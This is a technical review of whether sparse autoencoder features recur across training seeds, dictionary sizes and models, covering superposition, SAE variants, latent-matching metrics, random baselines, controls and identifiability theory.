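# Universality of sparse dictionary features across models and training runs

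## Sparse dictionaries and what it means for a feature to recur

A sparse dictionary is a long list of directions that researchers extract from a neural network's internal activity. They hope that each direction, or feature, represents one recognisable thing in the input, such as Arabic script, a percent sign or an adverb of frequency. They usually extract the directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network. An SAE's training starts from random numbers, and SAEs can be trained on many different networks, so it matters whether the same features appear each time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks, call this the question of universality.

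### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which all layers communicate. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. An activation vector is a vector recorded at one place in the network while the model processes one token, either in the residual stream or at the inside or output of a single layer.

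The mathematics of the residual stream doesn't favour any one coordinate. Rotating the whole space, along with every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would give a model that behaves exactly as before. (Real models depart from this a little. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute this to the optimiser, which rescales each coordinate separately during training.) Two models trained separately therefore share no common set of axes, which makes them awkward to compare.

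In a transformer's feedforward (MLP) layers, by contrast, an activation function acts on each coordinate separately. This gives the coordinates a special status, and they are called "neurons". Some neurons respond to a single concept, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

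A popular explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like faint activity in others, which is called interference. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, they are seldom active together and interference does little harm.

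Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed this in a network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. With dense features, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) states the general rule that feature directions can stay perpendicular as long as a model represents no more features than it has dimensions, but must overlap beyond that number.

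A neuron can become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a case with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Neurons are also a better basis than early work implied. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE features. The case for dictionaries is therefore weaker than it looked in 2022, although researchers still need some method of finding directions in the residual stream, which has no privileged axes.

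### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, one can try to recover the list. Bricken and colleagues did this with SAEs on a one-layer transformer. In parallel work, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied SAEs to a model with six layers. An SAE takes an activation vector *x* and computes two things:

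z = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + d

The first line is the encoder. *E* is a matrix, *e* a vector of offsets, and σ an activation function that sets most entries of the result to zero. The vector *z* is usually much longer than *x*, and each of its entries is the activation of one latent. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the input as x̂, an offset *d* plus a weighted sum of the columns of *D*. Each latent thus owns one row of *E*, its encoder row, which sets how strongly it responds, and one column of *D*, its decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when active. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small over millions or billions of activation vectors:

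L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises using many latents at once, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two.

SAE variants differ mainly in σ and S. The original kind uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and takes S to be the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty). A known flaw of this penalty is that it depends on the size of an activation as well as its presence, so it shrinks every activation towards zero. The TopK SAE of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024) has no sparsity penalty. It keeps the *k* largest latents for each input, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error, with an auxiliary term to keep latents from becoming permanently inactive. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Under the TopK rule, whether a latent is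 active depends on the values of the other latents, so a latent with identical weights could behave differently in another dictionary.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced the third common variant, JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold. Suppose the encoder produces 2 when a feature is present and 0.3 when it is absent. ReLU lets both values through. Lowering the offset by 0.5 turns the 0.3 into 0 but also reduces the 2 to 1.5. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.5 turns the 0.3 into 0 and leaves the 2 unchanged. The sparsity penalty counts the active latents regardless of their size. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU's reconstructions were at least as faithful as those of TopK at equal sparsity.

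These losses reward a sparse and accurate reconstruction. Two quite different dictionaries may score equally well, and no term in the losses favors learning the same one on every training run.

This report follows Paulo and Belrose (2026), *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, in using "latent" for a piece of the SAE and "feature" for the concept it may stand for. Two dictionaries may share features, but they never share latents.

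### What can change between two dictionaries

A feature might survive one kind of change and not another. Seven kinds matter here:

- the SAE seed, which fixes the random starting weights of the dictionary while the network under study stays the same;
- the dictionary size, or number of latents;
- the training data, meaning the text whose activations the SAE learns from;
- the model seed, which fixes the random start of the network itself;
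- the model size;
- the model family, for instance Llama instead of Gemma, which usually brings a different design and different training text;
- the checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from partway through its own training.

The first three keep the network fixed, so any difference comes from the dictionary. The other four are harder to interpret, because a changed network normally needs a new dictionary too. When Bricken and colleagues compared two transformers that differed only in their seeds, they trained a separate SAE on each. They note that a feature without a close match could mean that the transformers had learned different things, or that the two dictionaries had broken similar things into different features. Retraining the dictionary on one fixed network therefore gives a baseline for the other comparisons.

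### Five claims about recurrence

Saying that a feature recurred can mean at least five things. For example, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs from different seeds on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each SAE had a latent that an automatic labelling system described in terms of adverbs of frequency, such as "often". The two latents had a similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same direction, so by this measure the feature recurred. The variations on this example below are hypothetical unless a source is named.

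The simplest claim is that two latents have *the same direction*, meaning that they add the same vector to the reconstruction. But their encoder rows, which determine when each latent is active, can differ. One latent might respond to "often" and "sometimes" while the other also responds to "every Tuesday". In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) constructed the extreme case by copying SAEs for image models, keeping every decoder direction but shuffling the encoder rows among the latents. Every direction still matched perfectly, but no latent had the same effect as its counterpart.

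Two latents have *the same activation pattern* if they respond to the same tokens with the same relative strength. Latents in different models can share an activation pattern even when they cannot share a direction. The residual stream has 512 dimensions in Pythia 70M and 768 in Pythia 160M, so a direction in one model does not exist in the other, but both models could have a latent that activates only on "often", "rarely" and "sometimes". Even if the dimensions were equal, comparing directions directly would be meaningless because the axes can be rotated freely.

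Two dictionaries can also span *the same subspace* without sharing individual features. Suppose one dictionary has four perpendicular directions, for "always", "often", "seldom" and "never". A second dictionary could span the same four-dimensional space with four other perpendicular directions, each an equal blend of the first four with varying signs. Every cosine between the two sets is then 0.5 or −0.5, so a search for matching features, which commonly requires at least 0.7, finds none. Yet both dictionaries have found the subspace in which the model represents frequency adverbs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report a similar effect in real SAEs, which they call basis ambiguity, where features that do not recur individually still lie in a subspace that does.

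*The same geometric relations* means that features are arranged similarly in both models. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the features of two models may form similar shapes even where the features themselves differ, so that a rotation or a similar transformation would map one shape onto the other. The paper cites earlier findings that the months of the year lie in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. For the adverbs, "often" might be close to "usually" and far from "never" in both models. The arrangements can differ even when the activation patterns agree perfectly. For example, the frequency adverbs might be near other expressions of time in one model and near "most" and "few" in another.

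The last claim is that two latents have *the same causal effect*, meaning that removing the adverb latent's contribution from the activations changes the model's predictions in the same way as removing the partner latent's. Matching activity does not guarantee this. Bricken and colleagues found two latents in separately trained transformers that both respond to an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations. Their activations correlate at 0.98, but their direct effects on the model's vocabulary correlate negatively. Both latents strongly promote the full stop that comes next in the citation, and they differ only in their small effects on other tokens. When Bricken and colleagues weighted effects by the tokens that actually came next, latents with similar activity mostly had similar weighted effects. Whether two latents have the same effect therefore depends on which effects one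 counts. Groups of latents can also match in effect when single latents do not: if a second dictionary splits the adverb feature into frequent and infrequent, removing both halves may do what removing the one latent did in the first.

Some of these claims imply others. If every direction in a dictionary recurs, the subspaces and the geometry recur too. But the subspaces and geometry can recur without every direction recurring, and recurring directions alone don't guarantee that activation patterns or effects recur.

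### Real features or a useful description

Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. They stay agnostic, but take recurrence as a sign that features have some existence beyond individual models. Paulo and Belrose draw the opposite lesson from retraining dictionaries with different seeds. Two dictionaries shared only 30% of their features on Llama 3 8B and 42% on Pythia 160M, and Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition". The dispute matters in practice because some researchers hoped to list *all* of a model's features and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. That plan requires the list to be complete and unique.

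Neither inference is conclusive. Features might recur because two SAEs share a biased training recipe, as Bricken and colleagues partly concede. Real features might also fail to recur if the model has far more of them than the dictionary can hold and each run learns a different selection.

Recurrence also matters for practical reasons. A researcher who has labelled thousands of latents would like to reuse the labels after the next training run. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field should prioritize consistency between runs because cumulative progress depends on it. Recurrence across models matters for a similar reason, since much interpretability work uses small networks in the hope that the findings hold for large ones.

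Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two forms of universality. *Strong universality* is the claim that the same features and circuits (features and the weights that link them) arise in all models trained in similar ways. *Weak universality* is the claim that models follow common principles, but each implements them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

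They tested both on small networks trained to combine the elements of mathematical groups. The simplest case is clock arithmetic with 113 hours. A network can solve it by turning each number into a rotation, composing the two rotations and reading off the answer, and many different rotation speeds work. Other groups need larger matrices in place of rotations, but the method is the same, and mathematicians know the full list of matrix families a network could use. Every network that Chughtai and colleagues examined, over seven groups and two architectures, used this method, but the families it used depended on the seed. In 50 runs on the group of reorderings of five objects, the networks most often learned two of the six non-trivial families, usually the same two. Some runs learned others or more than two, and none learned the largest. The order in which the families appeared during training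 also varied.

Chughtai and colleagues count this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality, and suggest that real tasks may have a "periodic table" of features, of which each network learns some. On that view, a feature can be real and still be missing from a given model. The idea is less helpful for explaining differences between SAE seeds. The network is fixed in that case, so if a feature disappears when someone retrains the dictionary, the model cannot be the reason.

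## How features are matched and scored

The latents of an SAE have no particular order. Paulo and Belrose point out that one can shuffle the rows of a trained encoder, shuffle the columns of the decoder to match, and get an SAE that computes the same function with the same features, although its weight matrices look different. So even if two training runs learned identical features, latent 17 in one need not correspond to latent 17 in the other. To compare two dictionaries, one needs a measure of similarity between latents and a rule for choosing which latents to compare, and the reported overlap depends on both.

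### Similarity between two latents

Most studies start from the *decoder cosine*. For latent i of one dictionary and latent j of another, with decoder directions dᵢ and d′ⱼ, it is

cos(i, j) = dᵢ · d′ⱼ / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖d′ⱼ‖)

The *decoder cosine* is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The *encoder cosine* applies the same formula to the encoder rows. Both can be computed from the weights without running the model. Training usually starts with the decoder as a copy of the encoder. Paulo and Belrose found that the two cosines stay strongly correlated, although the matrices can diverge during training.

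Studies differ in how they handle the sign of the cosine similarity. Song and colleagues take the absolute value, a convention from independent component analysis, where the sign of a component is arbitrary. The sign usually matters in an SAE because activations are normally nonnegative. The absolute cosine therefore scores a latent that adds *d* and one that adds −*d* as identical, even though they push the reconstruction in opposite directions.

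*Activation correlation* compares when latents respond. One runs both dictionaries over the same text, records the activations zᵢ and z′ⱼ at every token, and computes

r(i, j) = Cov(zᵢ, z′ⱼ) / √(Var(zᵢ) Var(z′ⱼ))

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant of correlation that doesn't subtract the means. This makes almost no difference for latents that are rarely active. But if two unrelated on-off latents are each active on half of all tokens, their ordinary correlation is 0, while the variant gives 0.5.

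Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder cosine and activation similarity can disagree completely, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. Latents with the same decoder direction may never be active together if their encoder rows differ enough. Latents from two dictionaries can also have perpendicular decoder directions but exactly the same activations, for example when each dictionary builds a single feature from two perpendicular directions that always switch on together.

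The same paper defines a *causal similarity*. One removes a latent's contribution, records how the model's output changes on each token, and takes the cosine between the changes for two latents, averaged over the text. If the rest of the model were linear, this would be a product:

causal similarity = activation similarity × cosine of the two directions after the rest of the model has transformed them

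Two latents with an activation similarity of 0.6 could then have a causal similarity of at most 0.6, however well their directions agreed. Perpendicular directions could have identical effects if later layers turned both into the same output. Real models aren't linear, so the product is an approximation that holds for small changes.

### Choosing the pairs

Suppose two dictionaries have three latents each, with these decoder cosines:

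| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The simplest rule, nearest-neighbour matching, gives each latent of A its most similar latent in B. Averaging the resulting cosines gives the *mean maximum cosine*:

MMC(A→B) = (1/n_A) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(i, j)

Here A1 and A2 are both matched to B1, A3 is matched to B3, and B2 is left unmatched. The score is (0.95 + 0.92 + 0.60) / 3 ≈ 0.823. Starting from B instead gives (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.60) / 3 ≈ 0.817, so the score depends on the direction of the comparison. Some studies average the two scores.

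One-to-one matching lets each latent be used only once. Three latents allow six pairings, and the best of them is A1–B2, A2–B1, A3–B3, with a mean of (0.90 + 0.92 + 0.60) / 3 ≈ 0.81. Taking the largest cosine first would be a mistake, since A1–B1 leaves A2 with B2 and lowers the mean to 0.65. For thousands of latents nobody could try every pairing, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without doing so. Song and colleagues call the mean similarity under this pairing the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries of *n* latents,

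PW-MCC = (1/n) max_π Σᵢ |cos(i, π(i))|

where π runs over all one-to-one pairings. Despite the name, it's an average of cosines between decoder directions and involves no activations. In experiments with artificial data, where the true features are known, the same formula can compare a learned dictionary with the true one.

Many papers report a count of shared features instead of a mean. At a threshold of 0.7, nearest-neighbour and Hungarian matching both count two of the three latents in A as shared. At 0.9, nearest-neighbour matching still counts two, while Hungarian matching counts two if a cosine of exactly 0.90 qualifies and one otherwise.

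A threshold of 0.7 counts two latents as the same feature if they are within about 46 degrees of each other. In the example, the cosines in the table imply that A2, B1, A1 and B2 lie almost in one plane, in that order, with gaps of 23, 18 and 26 degrees. A1 and A2 are then about 41 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.75, so the 0.7 rule would count two latents *of the same dictionary* as the same feature. One could just as well say that both dictionaries cover the same range of directions and divide it at different places.

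Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder cosines and once on the encoder cosines, and count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. If the encoder cosines in the example favoured A1–B1 and A2–B2, this rule would find no shared features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separately reports the fraction of latents that get the same partner in both matchings. Gerasimov and colleagues are more lenient and accept any decoder cosine of at least 0.7, even if several latents match the same one. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the mean maximum cosine, the fraction of latents whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and the number of shared features under a rule like Paulo and Belrose's.

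In practice the pairing rule can matter less than the example suggests. Paulo and Belrose found that the vast majority of latents had the same cosine under Hungarian matching as under nearest-neighbour matching, and the fraction of shared features hardly changed. However, Hungarian matching needs more memory and computing time. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents have about a billion cosines between them, and two of 131,072 latents have 17 billion, which take up roughly 69 gigabytes at four bytes each. Nearest-neighbour matching can process these in pieces, while the standard Hungarian method needs the whole table. Its worst-case running time also grows with the cube of the dictionary size, so doubling the dictionary multiplies that time by eight.

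The mean cosine similarity of matched pairs can obscure how many features are shared, more so than the choice of pairing does. A mean of 0.6 could come from half the pairs scoring 0.95 and half scoring 0.25, in which case half the features are shared, or from every pair scoring 0.6, in which case none are. Paulo and Belrose's matched cosines fall into two groups, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated latents. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, deals with this by reporting the mean and median along with the shares of pairs above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

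Scores also depend on the similarity measure. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) scored the same dictionaries for an image model in three ways. ReLU SAEs scored 0.53 by decoder cosine, 0.60 by comparing how strongly matched latents responded to each of 50,000 images, and 0.42 by correlation between activations. Pairing latents by their responses to images instead of their decoder directions changed these scores by at most 0.03 and did not change the ranking of the SAE types. Two papers that use different measures may therefore report scores of 0.6 and 0.5 for equally consistent dictionaries.

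### Unequal dictionaries and split features

One-to-one matching can overstate similarity when one dictionary is larger. Song and colleagues' general formula matches only as many latents as the smaller dictionary has, so a dictionary of 1,000 latents that all reappear in one of 10,000 scores a perfect 1, although 9,000 latents have no partner. Nearest-neighbour matching has a similar bias, because a wide enough network can score as similar to networks that are unrelated to each other. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) construct two networks of three units each, X and Y, whose units are unrelated, and a third network, Z, of six. The nearest-neighbour score is 0 between X and Y, but 1 between Z and each of them.

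Their remedy comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods at the lowest cost. Every unit of one network holds an equal share of a total mass of 1, and so does every unit of the other. A transport plan *P* says how much mass goes from unit i to unit j, and the score is

s(A, B) = max_P Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ · similarity(i, j)

The mass leaving each unit in network A must add up to 1/n_A, and the mass arriving at each unit in network B must add up to 1/n_B. If Z consists of copies of the units in X and Y, only half of X's mass can go to its own copies, so the score between X and Z is 0.5. For networks of equal size, the best plan is the best one-to-one pairing, although ties can allow plans that split units and score equally well. Allowing fractions also makes the best pairing practical to compute, because a standard optimisation problem replaces a search through every possible pairing.

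With equal weights, a latent that rarely fires counts as much as one that fires constantly. Suvorikova and colleagues instead weight each latent by its energy, which is its mean squared activation. Their method also handles splitting, where several latents in one dictionary divide up the activations of a single latent in the other. If two latents each take half of the original's energy, each has an activation similarity of only √(1/2) ≈ 0.71 with it. With four equal latents, the similarity drops to 0.5. A search for single matches would miss these, but a transport plan can send a quarter of the original's mass to each of the four.

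In one example, from five SAEs for a tiny model of children's stories, two latents in different SAEs both had "mom", "dad" and "my" as their top tokens. The plan sent 98.75% of the first latent's mass to the second, but this was only 54.76% of the mass the second received. The match is therefore nearly complete when measured from the first latent, but only about half complete when measured from the second. Suvorikova and colleagues warn that such fractions do not show that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the output.

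Energy weights make the score depend on the text. For the same five SAEs, the mean transport cost was slightly higher on stories about families (1.054) than on stories about animals (1.028), though this difference was not consistent in larger models. Faint latents still matter under this weighting. In the larger models, the faintest latents, which together held 10% of the energy, produced 28–40% of the disagreement between SAE seeds. Suvorikova and colleagues also add a smoothing term to the optimisation. It makes the transport plan unique but spreads its mass more widely, so even a dictionary compared with itself has a nonzero cost. At their heaviest smoothing, correcting for this removed about 75% of the measured difference between the two topics.

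### Comparing the contexts in which latents fire

Optimal transport can also measure the distance between two individual latents. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) uses it to match latents between layers of one model. Decoder cosine similarity may be unreliable for this because SAEs for different layers learn to reconstruct different activations.

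Their method describes each latent by the 500 tokens on which it is most active, weighted by how active it is. It then replaces every token with the model's activation vector at a single reference layer, so that latents from both layers become weighted clouds of points in the same space. The distance between two latents is the smallest cost of moving one cloud onto the other:

W(i, j) = min_π Σ_pq π_pq · c(p, q)

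Here c(p, q) is the distance between point p of one cloud and point q of the other, and the plan π must match the weights of both clouds. Two latents that fire in similar contexts can be close even if they share no tokens. Multiplying all of a latent's activations by a constant does not change the distance. Computing the full distance for every pair of latents would be slow, so Cao and colleagues first compare the centres of the clouds and then compute the full distance only for the 25 nearest candidates.

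The test covered 100 random latents for each pair of layers. A language model captioned every latent from its activating tokens and then judged whether the captions of matched latents were similar. The table gives the percentage judged similar, alongside the results of two earlier methods that compare decoder vectors directly.

| Layers matched | Cao and colleagues | Feature Flow (decoder cosine) | SAE Match (decoder distance) |
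|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

The advantage is large on Gemma and small on GPT-2. A likely reason is that the GPT-2 SAEs read the residual stream, where a direction can persist from layer to layer, while the Gemma SAEs read the outputs of separate MLP layers. For Gemma's layers 12 and 13, describing each latent by its 500 strongest tokens gave a result of about 59%. Using 16 tokens gave 61%, and using only the strongest token gave 38%.

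The captions favour this method somewhat, since both the captions and the distance are based on activating tokens. Cao and colleagues also swapped matched latents into the reconstruction and measured the model's prediction loss. On Gemma's layers 12 and 13, the loss was 2.74784 with their matches and 2.74774 with Feature Flow's. This difference is very small, so the evidence supports the claim that transport finds latents with similar descriptions, but not that it finds latents with the same function.

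### How well random directions match

A best-match cosine is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. The cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. In 768 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.036, and *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a paper on search systems, notes that over 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine within ±0.108.

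But matching picks the best of *n* candidates. The chance that a random cosine exceeds *t* shrinks roughly like e^(−dt²/2), so about n·e^(−dt²/2) candidates exceed it. Setting this number to 1 gives the typical best match:

t ≈ √(2 ln n / d)

For d = 768 and n = 32,768, the size of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries for Pythia 160M, the formula gives 0.16, or 0.17 with absolute cosines. The exact distribution puts the typical best match at about 0.15. For d = 64 and n = 2,048, the formula gives 0.49 and the exact distribution about 0.41. The formula overestimates the best match in both cases, and the error grows as d shrinks.

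*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the corresponding law for the closest pair among *n* random directions. The pair's squared cosine times *d* is close to 4 ln n − ln ln n when *d* is large enough. The 4 replaces the 2 because *n* directions form about n²/2 pairs, and the simple formula leaves out small corrections like the second term. The closest pair has a cosine of about 0.21 in the larger setting and 0.57 in the smaller one.

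A threshold of 0.7 is a convention for how close two latents must be to count as the same. In 768 dimensions, it is so far above chance that random directions will never reach it. Pairs with much lower cosines can still be far from random. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, the pairs on which encoder and decoder matching disagreed had an average cosine of 0.33, about twice the chance level for a best match. In 64 dimensions, two unrelated dictionaries would produce a mean maximum cosine of 0.4, and some random pairs would exceed a threshold of 0.5.

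Real dictionaries aren't random, however. If the directions in both were concentrated in the same 64 of the 768 dimensions, the chance level would be that of a 64-dimensional space, which is a reason to measure the chance level. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, rotated one of two dictionaries at random, which preserves the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other. No pair then reached 0.7. But the rotation also moves any subspace the dictionaries share, so it can't rule out that latents match merely because both dictionaries are concentrated in the same region.

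Lim and colleagues therefore also checked the activations. In their two sparser settings, latents matched by decoder cosine had a median activation correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. In those SAEs, at least, a high decoder cosine identified a specific counterpart rather than just a nearby latent.

### Comparing different models

Cosine similarities between the decoder vectors of dictionaries trained on different models are meaningless, because each model has its own axes and often its own width. Low values are therefore not evidence that the features differ.

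Activation correlation avoids this because it compares lists of activations over tokens, which have the same length for any two models that process the same text. The tokens do have to line up, however. If one model's tokenizer keeps "infrequently" as one token and another's splits it into three, there is no obvious way to pair their activations, so Lan and colleagues compare only models that share a tokenizer. Activation correlation can also miss rare features. Lan and colleagues used about 30,000 tokens for the Pythia models, and a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens will probably not fire in a sample of that size.

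Lan and colleagues pair each latent with its most correlated latent in the other model. They drop pairs whose top tokens are punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs that share no keyword among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several latents matched the same one. Typically about 20% of the pairs are left. They then write the decoder directions of the remaining pairs into two matrices, X and Y, so that row i of each belongs to the same pair. The rows of X may differ in length from those of Y. They use two methods to compare the whole matrices.

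*Singular value canonical correlation analysis* (SVCCA) first reduces each matrix to its main directions of variation, U_X and U_Y, to remove noise. It then finds the weights *a* and *b* that maximize the correlation between U_X·a and U_Y·b across the pairs. It repeats this for further weights whose projections are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the best correlations. A high score means a linear map can carry much of one arrangement of features onto the other. The map may stretch the space as well as rotate it.

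*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) computes the distance between every two features within X, does the same within Y, and measures the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. For example, the distances between "often" and "usually", "often" and "never", and "usually" and "never" might be 0.4, 1.2 and 1.3 in one model and 0.5, 1.0 and 1.4 in the other. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. Stretching the space in one direction can change the order, which makes RSA stricter than SVCCA in this respect. A third option, Procrustes alignment, finds the rotation that best aligns one set of points with the other. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) describes a version that pads the smaller space with zeros.

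SVCCA and RSA score how the features in a given set of pairs are arranged, so features that the filters removed don't lower the score. Well-matched pairs can still score poorly. Lan and colleagues mention that a set of pairs with a mean activation correlation of 0.6 can have an SVCCA score of 0.03. Small sets inflate SVCCA scores because the weights can fit noise more easily. In one comparison of Pythia models, randomly shuffled pairs scored 0.05 for a set of 228 features about time and 0.15 for a set of 24 about emotions.

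### Controls

A claim that features recur is only as good as the alternatives it rules out. These checks cover the main ones:

- Shuffled pairs. Lan and colleagues keep the same features, pair them at random up to 1,000 times, and ask how often the score is as high as the real one. For groups of features about one topic they also draw random groups of the same size, since any two groups might look alike.
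- A network with random weights. Text has regularities of its own, and an SAE can pick these up from a network that has learned nothing. Lan and colleagues trained SAEs on a Pythia 70M whose weights, apart from the embeddings, were random. These explained 63–80% of the variance, against 70–82% for the real model, so good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the network learned. Their features bore little geometric resemblance to those of the real model. A harder test would compare two *different* random networks with each other, which would show how much agreement the text produces by itself.
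- Separate initializations. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same random seed. They suspect that this explains earlier success in matching latents between its layers. The order of the training data matters as well. Paulo and Belrose, like Lim and colleagues, changed the seed but fed every SAE the same data in the same order, which probably makes matching easier.
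- A check for dead latents, which never fire. They get little or no training, so they can lower the overlap between SAEs with different seeds and could raise it between SAEs with the same one. In Lim and colleagues' least sparse SAEs, 69% of latents were dead. Only 3.4% of all latents were stable, but about 16% of the live ones were. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* instead filters by weights, and leaves out latents whose encoder row and decoder direction have a cosine of 0.1 or less.
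- A second kind of similarity for the pairs that matched. Activation correlations can confirm that latents with similar directions respond to the same tokens, as in Lim and colleagues' study, but not that they do the same thing in the model. Li suggests reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the output alongside how many have a high decoder cosine.

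## What theory and synthetic data say about unique dictionaries

A dictionary learning method is identifiable if the data allow only one solution. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines this for SAEs without referring to true features. Suppose two SAEs with the same settings train independently on unlimited data from the same source. The method is nearly identifiable if reordering the second SAE's latents, and flipping the signs of some, can bring both its decoder directions and its activations close to those of the first. Mathematicians studied when dictionaries are identifiable long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model.

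### When only one dictionary fits

Suppose every data vector is *y* = A*a*, where the columns of A are the true directions and the code *a* is *k*-sparse, meaning at most *k* of its entries are nonzero. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) ask whether a different matrix of the same size could also produce the data from *k*-sparse codes. A matrix doesn't count as different if its columns are just those of A reordered or rescaled.

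Uniqueness is easy to show when *k* = 1. Every data vector then lies on one of several lines through the origin, so any dictionary of the same size must have one direction along each line. This holds even when many of the lines lie in the same plane.

When two directions can be active at a time, a dictionary for points in the plane is no longer unique. Nelson and colleagues build an example that, apart from scaling, contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The point (3, 3) is both 3·(1, 0) + 3·(0, 1) and 2·(1, 0.5) + 2·(0.5, 1). If coefficients may be negative, either pair can produce every point in the plane, so a dictionary containing only the first pair fits as well as one containing only the second. Even when the dictionary contains all four directions, the same point can have more than one code. Nelson and colleagues use this to prove that two SAEs can have identical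 dictionaries and still activate different latents.

The *spark condition* rules such cases out:

A*a* = A*a*′ implies *a* = *a*′, for all *k*-sparse *a* and *a*′

The spark of a matrix is the size of its smallest set of linearly dependent columns, and the condition is spark(A) > 2*k*. In a plane, any three directions are dependent, so the spark is at most 3, while *k* = 2 requires at least 5. In 768 dimensions, random directions have a spark of 769, which allows up to 384 active latents, so a random dictionary easily meets the condition at the sparsity of most SAEs. The condition is hard to check for a trained dictionary because computing the spark is NP-hard (*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, 2025).

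Data with noise call for a stricter condition, because a small error can swap one direction for another that is nearly parallel. The usual choice is the *restricted isometry property*, which requires that for some small δ and every sufficiently sparse *z*

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

In other words, any small group of directions must be almost perpendicular.

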